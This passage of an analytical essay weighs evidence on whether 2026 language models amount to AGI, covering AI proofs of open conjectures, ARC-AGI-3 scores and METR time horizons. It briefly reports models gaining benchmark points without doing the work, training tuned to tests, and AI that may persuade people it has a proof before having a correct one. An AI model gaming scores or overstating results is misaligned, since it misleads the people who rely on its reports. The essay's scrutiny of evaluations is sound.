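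His better argument concerns background knowledge. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if she knows that many people have been making convincing fake fruit. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours and that developers trained LLMs on an enormous amount of human writing, so imitation is a more plausible explanation for a good essay from an LLM than from a person. This seems right. The same essay is therefore weaker evidence when a machine writes it, and a better test is to look for behaviour that imitation would be unlikely to produce.

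Quattrociocchi and colleagues give two examples of similar behaviour with different causes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the pigeons could then do this with photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In the second example, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru and colleagues, 2025) compared three LLMs' reliability ratings of 7,715 English-language news sites with expert ratings. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, the models often agreed with human evaluators on the final label but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers.

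Both examples show that a narrow test can mislead, but they don't show that behaviour in general is a poor guide, because further behaviour reveals the difference in each case. A pigeon fails as soon as the task changes, and the models' overconfidence is visible in what they write. The models tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and LLaMa 3.1, were also far behind the best systems of 2026. The comparison supports using wider tests, including tests of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

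In *AI and the human mind*, a reply that *Nature* published in April, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that people and LLMs are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how the human mind works, so intelligence is our best explanation for what people do. For LLMs, he argues, the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction is already a sufficient explanation. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that this mechanism cannot fully account for LLMs' behaviour.

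That requirement is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of neurons, people would still be intelligent. Behavior can be correctly explained both in terms of parts and in terms of intelligence.

Next-word prediction also describes only the first stage of how developers train a model, not what the trained model does inside. Evolution selected human brains for their contribution to survival and reproduction, but that alone doesn't explain how people do algebra. In Johnson's article, Leon Bergen says that researchers lack a detailed account of how LLMs' abilities emerged.

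Researchers have worked out some of the internal mechanisms of LLMs. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) mentions "induction heads", small parts of a network that search the preceding text for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a story introduces a character called Marla Quint, induction heads help the model follow "Marla" with "Quint" later, even if that name never appeared in training. This procedure is very simple, but it is general and works on new material. The same contributor cites mixed results on whether LLMs build systematic internal models of the world.

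None of this would persuade Feser, who rejects inference to the best explanation here. He compares AI to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. However convincing their tricks become, we know they aren't magic because we know what kind of methods they use. Likewise, he argues, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning, so better programs only simulate intelligence more convincingly.

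The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a magician only appears to saw a woman in half, while a machine that produces a valid proof has really produced one. Feser can reply that the machine still doesn't understand the proof. But that view is compatible with machines that do everything people hope AGI will do, and it gives no reason to expect them later rather than sooner.

### Odd failures and moving goalposts

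Other critics accept the method but deny that LLMs pass. A common objection is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text and should fail on truly new problems. Some people express this mathematically, saying that LLMs can interpolate between examples but not extrapolate beyond them. This distinction is hard to apply to data with many dimensions. Suppose a system is trained on 1,000 examples, each described by 5,000 independent numbers. A new example will fall within the training range on any one number about 99.8% of the time, but only about one new example in 22,000 will do so on all 5,000. By that measure, almost everything the system does is extrapolation. A more useful question is how different a problem can be from the training examples before performance drops.

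LLMs also state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues answer that people have false memories and cognitive biases too. That is true, but the errors are of different kinds, as critics on Daily Nous pointed out, and a professor can usually say which parts of an answer might be wrong. Another objection is that LLMs need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This argument works less well for general intelligence than for chess skill, because many people consider the ability to learn new skills quickly to be part of general intelligence.

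*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even very capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to us, and that such failures alone don't disprove general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues also accuse some sceptics of demanding something new after every AI success. According to Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026), sceptics once demanded chess, and later poetry and law exams. Some of these changes were reasonable. Before Deep Blue, it was a fair guess that world-class chess required general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so it made sense to stop treating chess as a test. The accusation is fairer against people who never say in advance what would change their minds. It doesn't apply well to Marcus, whose kitchen test and four others are specific enough for a machine to pass.

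### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI's launch materials for Astra made no formal claim to AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Greg Brockman made the claim at a briefing on 3 September. He thought that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified but added "I think we're there", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

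Four days later, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, although he had already said in the spring that AGI had arrived. Brockman shared the post and said the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today (2026).

The vagueness about dates may be justified, because the measurements don't show a clear threshold at Astra. Brockman stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests this ability, it scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. That is a solid improvement, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models the same overall score, 61. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, praised Astra's result but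 said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

OpenAI has also used more than one definition of AGI. Besides the standard in its charter, it has described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans this meant, at what tasks, and with what tools. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to share this doubt. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* recounts that days before the launch he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing term". If he is right, we can learn very little about the model from Brockman's announcement.

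Marcus criticised Huang for giving no evidence or definition and called the statement an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He published his own ten-point definition and judged that Astra met one or two points. Walsh said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He also thinks there may never be a single test for AGI, because "general" covers too much.

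Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible product of intelligence, not part of it, and criticize industry leaders for judging AGI by it. By Chen and colleagues' definition, AGI existed before Astra. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote on Leiter Reports in February that LLMs had reached human-level intelligence more than two years earlier.

### Facts and words

We can test whether a dispute is about the word "AGI" by dropping the word and seeing whether the two sides still expect different things. Legg and Chen could agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Legg requires the things people can typically do and Chen accepts large gaps. Their disagreement is mostly about words, and so is the question of whether a system needs a body. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the *Nature* argument, makes this point about the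 whole debate. It argues that human-level intelligence is made up of many intertwined abilities, so AGI is already here in one sense and not in another.

Walsh's prediction that an eight-year-old can do things Astra can't is a factual claim. Marcus and Huang disagree partly about facts, since others can check how many of the ten points Astra meets, but whether those points define AGI is a choice about how to use the term.

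Feser's disagreement with Chen fits neither description well. Feser thinks there is a fact about whether a machine understands anything, but that no test of its performance could reveal it. A hospital could choose a diagnostic system without considering whether it understands anything, but someone asking whether a machine has a mind would have to consider that question.

The dispute between Chen and Quattrociocchi matters most for judging whether AGI is near, because they disagree about how well LLMs handle problems unlike those in their training. Chen's side would have a much weaker case if the models' expert results turned out to depend on similar solutions in the training text. If models kept solving hard problems that nobody had solved before, that would greatly weaken the case made by Quattrociocchi's side.

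## Solving problems nobody had solved

When a model proves an open conjecture, it cannot have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had written one. Such results are the most direct evidence that an LLM is not just fast but smart, meaning that it can find a procedure for an unfamiliar problem. Models produced a series of these results in mathematics between May and November 2026.

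### From the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n. A grid with smaller spacing can do better. In a large unit grid, most points have 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until that distance becomes 1 gives each of those points 16 partners instead of 4. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the best grids of this kind. More precisely, he thought the number of pairs per point would grow more slowly than any fixed power of n, however small.

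In May an internal OpenAI model proved Erdős wrong. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that the company was trying on a collection of his problems. The model found arrangements with at least n^δ pairs per point, for some fixed δ above zero. Erdős had taken more and more points from a single number system, the Gaussian integers, which form a square grid. The model instead used an infinite sequence of increasingly complex number systems and projected points from them onto the plane. Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that δ can be as large as 0.014.

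The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people at OpenAI then used the company's coding tool, Codex, to improve the write-up. Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked the argument, simplified it and traced many of its ingredients to earlier papers. They published their shorter version, with their reflections, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

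Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, thinks people had missed the counterexample because finding it required someone to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős consistently believed, think that other number systems were worth exploring, and know a fairly specialised part of number theory. Sawin adds that the most natural way to generalise the grid gives Erdős's old answer in every number system, so anyone who tried it would have seen no reason to continue. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group like theirs would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's, but that nobody would have had a reason to assemble the group.

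Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For this disproof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and he suspects that the list is fairly short. When he first heard the news, he thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

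The next famous result was also a counterexample. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, the map is reversible locally, meaning that two points very close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that such a map must also be reversible as a whole, so that no two points land on the same spot, however far apart they are. On 20 July Alpöge announced this map:

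F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking the two points takes only school algebra, and checking the determinant takes a little calculus. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. A couple of days later, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians used to believe about the conjecture. Claude replied that it was still an open problem, as one would expect if the counterexample was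 not in its training data.

In September OpenAI settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents such a flow, a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up while its energy stays finite and the outside force on the fluid stays smooth. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate and verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

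On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The same day it announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude settled the Riemann hypothesis itself six weeks later. It states that certain points where a function called the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. If they do, the number of primes below any given number stays close to a known estimate. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in August, but had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

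Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes about six weeks of joint work in which Alpöge chose avenues to explore and Claude proposed and developed arguments. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that all 175,187 files compile, that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. Confirming that the theorem is the right one needs human judgement, because a computer would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

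This was a proof, so Gowers could not take the same comfort from it. In May, he had bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to explain away. It is unclear how original the proof is. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge does not yet understand all of it, and that his attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the quasi-Riemann proof combined many things people had already toyed with, but that the full proof looked very different to him at first glance.

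### How much of this was scale

About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes and produced the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly 100 years of nonstop work, and a human team given a century might have solved it too. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems in the same effort would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, so Navier–Stokes's share would be about $6.5 million.

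But volume alone can't explain the result. If a proof requires 20 decisions, with ten plausible options for each, there are 10^20 possible routes. Even if the agents had tried a new route with every token, they would have covered only about one in 770 million of them. They must have been good at recognising early which routes were worth following.

The case against brute force is even clearer for the Jacobian counterexample. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao calculates that for a map of this degree to have a constant Jacobian determinant, the coefficients of the determinant's nonconstant terms, about 1,300 in all, must be zero. Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so one would not expect a solution, and Tao thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find this one.

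The map works because of a hidden structure that mathematicians explained afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. The multiplication is therefore not reversible as a whole, but it is reversible locally, because one can still tell which factor was which if they change only slightly. The remaining difficulty is to reduce this map to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no fully satisfying explanation of why that works.

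Some of the other results needed far less computation. The OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in one go. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours, or seven agent-months, to show that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can also develop a singularity. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that ran many agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had no internet access, and the model was available before the unit distance disproof. The harness carried partial results and failed attempts forward from each round to the next, and after 15 rounds it had reached the central idea of OpenAI's construction. The experimenters knew by then that the problem was solvable, so the test was not blind, but it suggests that a good harness and repeated attempts can make up for some weakness in a model.

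People also gave the Navier–Stokes agents considerable help. OpenAI started the effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and knowing that a problem can be solved is a useful hint in Gowers's sense. Its researchers asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof, moved agents from other problems after the Euler result came in, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The agents also relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The two mathematicians had built singularities by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, but the force they needed was not smooth, an obstacle the agents overcame.

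Credit for the result is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems with Alpöge, appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from work he did using its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from his use of its models helped improve them.

A company can also try thousands of problems and announce the successes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the October manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that the three withdrawals were over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) puts the number attempted at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt. About 9% of the problems therefore saw a solution or progress, and the share fully solved must be lower. According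 to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had earlier improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23 of 67 problems and matched them on 36. Its 34% success rate is higher only because small improvements counted.

A rate of 9% is remarkable for open research problems, though it would be dreadful in accounting. A mathematician who made progress on 372 open problems in a lifetime would be famous. But mathematicians choose problems they have some hope of solving, so their success rate isn't comparable to the models' rate. The 9% rate does show that current models can't solve every problem they are given. Wood also points out that we can't tell from a published success how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

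### Games without instructions

Mathematics draws on knowledge, and LLMs have been trained on more of it than any person has read. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed a series of tests to remove that advantage. In 2019 he proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, someone who becomes a decent chess player after 20 games is more intelligent than someone who needs 20,000. Skill at any one task is weak evidence of intelligence by itself, because enough practice or programming can produce it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, therefore defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

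Its latest test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small video games, most of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a handful of controls, but gets no instructions and is not even told the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score for each level depends on the number of moves:

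level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If a person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating people by a wide margin, and later levels count more.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the four leading models scored 0.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with a different harness.

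The difference comes from what the model can remember between moves. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move and passes on only its visible reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also drops the oldest moves once the record grows too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

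ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar effect. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning effort, well above its best score in the standard harness. The 99.9% is probably fairer for comparing Astra with people, who don't forget their plan after every move. For comparing models, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly compares 62.7% with 7.8%, since both scores came from the standard harness. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, and it will publish both kinds of score from now on.

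Several figures for human performance seem to contradict each other. Some come from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 members of the public.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of games that at least two testers finished |
| 42% | Share of attempts at the public games in which the tester finished every level (145 of 342) |
| 48% | OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score on the public games |
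| 96% | Share of levels on which Astra used fewer moves than the median person who completed them |

All four can be true together. Every game can be solved by some people, but most attempts ended before the last level. A score near 100% means beating almost every level about as efficiently as the median person who beat it, and the average tester falls far short of that. The private games on which Astra scored 99.9% are also harder than the public ones. So with its reasoning preserved, Astra was much better at these games than a typical person.

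Astra cost far more per game than the testers did. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while testers received roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The benchmark counts only moves, so thinking longer before each one doesn't lower a system's score. Astra learns efficiently from experience with the game, but it is not yet cost-efficient.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike most situations outside a game, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect.

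### Training towards the test

People often suspect that developers trained for the test when a model scores well on a benchmark. The simplest way this happens is contamination, where the questions or answers leak into the training data. Keeping the questions private prevents contamination, but a company can still train on tasks of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how this could work. A model invents thousands of similar puzzles and attempts them, a program checks the answers, and developers train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After enough rounds, the puzzles in the real test are less unfamiliar to the model than they were meant to be.

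ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, whose puzzles use numbers to stand for colours. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct colours for the numbers, although the prompt never mentioned this mapping. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data.

A harness can also contain a human's solution. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built using a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The harness supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game, so the 97.1% score is little evidence of the model's ability to find strategies.

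Companies also choose which runs to publish. TNW reports that OpenAI revised five figures on Astra's launch page after publication. One of them, the rate at which Astra makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the result improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offers the more innocent explanation that models, settings and grading often keep changing until the last few hours before a launch.

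Some of these worries don't apply to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, because other people ran the test, using private games designed to differ from the public ones. But models went from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months, which would have been long enough to train on many home-made games in the same format. If Astra had become better at learning in general, we would expect similar gains on unrelated tests, where TNW reports mixed results. Artificial Analysis found that Astra invented fewer facts than its predecessor but did worse at banking support and at reasoning over long texts. The ARC-AGI-3 result is good evidence that models can now learn unfamiliar games quickly, but weaker evidence that this ability extends to any task.

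Contamination cannot explain solutions to open problems. The unit distance result is probably the cleanest example, because the model was a general one, OpenAI had not aimed it at that problem, and most experts expected the opposite answer. The Jacobian counterexample is nearly as good. Navier–Stokes is less clean because of the rumours and the dispute with Buckmaster. The wider objection that AI companies train their models intensively on mathematics still applies to all three. The results show that this training produces real discoveries, but not that a model could make discoveries in a field where nobody can train it in the same way.

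### Problems without a quick check

Proofs and games both give clear feedback. A step in a proof either follows or it doesn't, and a game moves on when the player completes the level. Developers can use this feedback to reward success automatically in training, and agents can use it to make thousands of attempts at a new problem and discard the ones that fail.

Many important problems offer neither advantage. Suppose 10,000 agents each write a plan for reducing homelessness in a city. Trying one plan takes years, the city cannot return to its starting point for the next, and the result also depends on rents, wages and the weather. Someone would have to pick a plan by judging how good it looks, and might pick the most persuasive one because there is no equivalent of Lean to expose the bad plans. Wood warns that even in mathematics, it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it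 has a proof than to produce a correct argument.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. On this view, the models do well wherever companies have paid to build the training, and the number of such fields is growing, but they aren't general reasoners.

OpenAI expects more transfer, arguing that the ability to keep a long argument coherent and connect distant ideas is also useful in biology and medicine. The company has an obvious interest in this being true, but the record of the unit distance model's reasoning gives the claim some support. Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians, read it and saw the model go quickly through ideas from many areas, then pursue the crucial one methodically. No checker could have identified that idea as promising in advance. Even a fully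 checkable problem requires many decisions that nobody can check at the time, and people need the same kind of judgement when they plan an experiment or diagnose a patient. It remains uncertain whether a sense for promising ideas in number theory helps with those other tasks.

According to OpenAI, Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Yet it scored 38.3% on the public ARC games with its reasoning preserved, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. This one case suggests that a model can make original discoveries in mathematics and still be worse than ordinary people at simple games. Two months later Astra was far better at the games, so a gap like this may close quickly once feedback is available, but the improvement doesn't show that mathematical ability closed it.

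The theorems and games are therefore strong evidence that machines will soon make original discoveries wherever a computer can check the answer. They are only moderate evidence that a machine will soon do everything a typical adult can do, because much of that can't be checked quickly. A series of good decisions in a field where outcomes take years to appear would be stronger evidence of this, but it would also take years to collect.

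## Longer tasks and the gap between tests and real work

Most jobs require less originality than proving a new theorem, but they take many steps and nobody checks each one. An engineer who spends a week finding out why a program is slow may never need a brilliant idea, but one wrong guess early on can waste the rest of the week. To do such work alone, a model has to keep making sensible decisions until the job is done.

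METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

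METR first times people on the tasks it uses to test AI models. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to jobs that take a professional more than a day, and a program scores each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models.

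METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. The geometric mean of one, two and four hours is two hours. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

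Next, METR puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got the points without doing the work. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where

- p is the chance that the model succeeds, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success;
- t is the time the task takes a person;
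- α is higher for more capable models;
- β sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer.

This is a logistic curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, according to Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, according to *The Real World vs the Graphs* by the technology writer Ramez Naam. On a curve through those two points, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are even at 16 hours, 2 to 1 at 8 hours, 4 to 1 (80%) at 4 hours, and 16 to 1 (94%) at one hour.

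A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across many models, Nguyen and Fithian find that repeated runs of one model on the same task all have the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running a model again after it fails therefore helps less than it would if every run had a 50% chance of success.

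The steps in a long task also have to depend on earlier ones. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR has in mind something more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### Extending the trend

In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They predicted that, if the trend carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long tasks within five years.

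Progress since then has been faster, and METR ran short of long tasks to measure it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which was still too few. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that its test suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

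In November METR published results on new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours and that it doubles about every 3.6 months. An increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months would imply a doubling every 4.2 months, so the estimated pace depends on which models and tasks are included.

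The time needed to reach any longer horizon is then

months = doubling time × log₂(target length / 27 hours)

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000.

| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Working year | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

If the recent pace continues from November 2026, models would complete half of month-long tasks by about September 2027 and half of year-long tasks by autumn 2028. At the older pace, they would reach those points by mid-2028 and mid-2030. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses the same lengths for a working month and year in its own projection, and describes its dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace products.

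These dates assume the doubling time stays constant. It could shorten if AI speeds up AI research, which METR thinks is already happening at Anthropic, or lengthen if companies run short of chips, money or good training tasks. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon were 12 hours instead of 27, the dates would be about four months later at the faster pace and eight months later at the slower one.

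The dates also assume that a task's length will keep predicting its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect this for tasks longer than the current ones. Checking it with four attempts at a single year-long task would cost $400,000 to $800,000 at the $50 to $100 an hour that METR has paid. Critics have also objected to basing the horizon on software tasks, to using tasks that a program can score, and to setting the success rate at 50%.

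### Tidy tasks and few timings

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with full instructions, rarely punish a single mistake and never require the model to coordinate with anyone. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that no model exceeded 30% on the messier half of the original tasks when METR's researchers split them by messiness. Witkin sees a strong case for making that the main result.

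METR agrees with much of the criticism. It compares a two-hour task in its suite to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when they are scored on the quality of the whole result and not only on passing automatic tests. But these objections mainly concern how long the horizon is, rather than how fast it is growing. Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks, and METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points. The 30% figure also describes models from early 2025 and before.

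Work that requires judgement is harder for models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but that they already usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Designing useful evaluations is an ordinary part of an AI researcher's job, so the models' failure to produce any is a serious gap, even though it comes from one small test.

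Witkin's other main criticism is of the human timings. The original graph used 286 successful attempts at 97 of its tasks, about three per task, by people METR found mostly through its staff's professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, so a slower worker earned more, although it also paid bonuses for speed. METR itself thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it timed lacked the background knowledge of someone who does similar work every day.

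If everyone took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to see how much such errors matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people. If so, the longest times would be too short, and the real growth would be faster than the graph shows.

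Contamination could also inflate the horizons. Witkin notes that most of the original tasks came from a collection in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions. However, contamination would not easily produce such a steady rise over six years.

### Hours are not units of ability

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic problem that nobody has a scale of AI capability with equal units, in the way that an extra degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding would matter far more than any later improvement.

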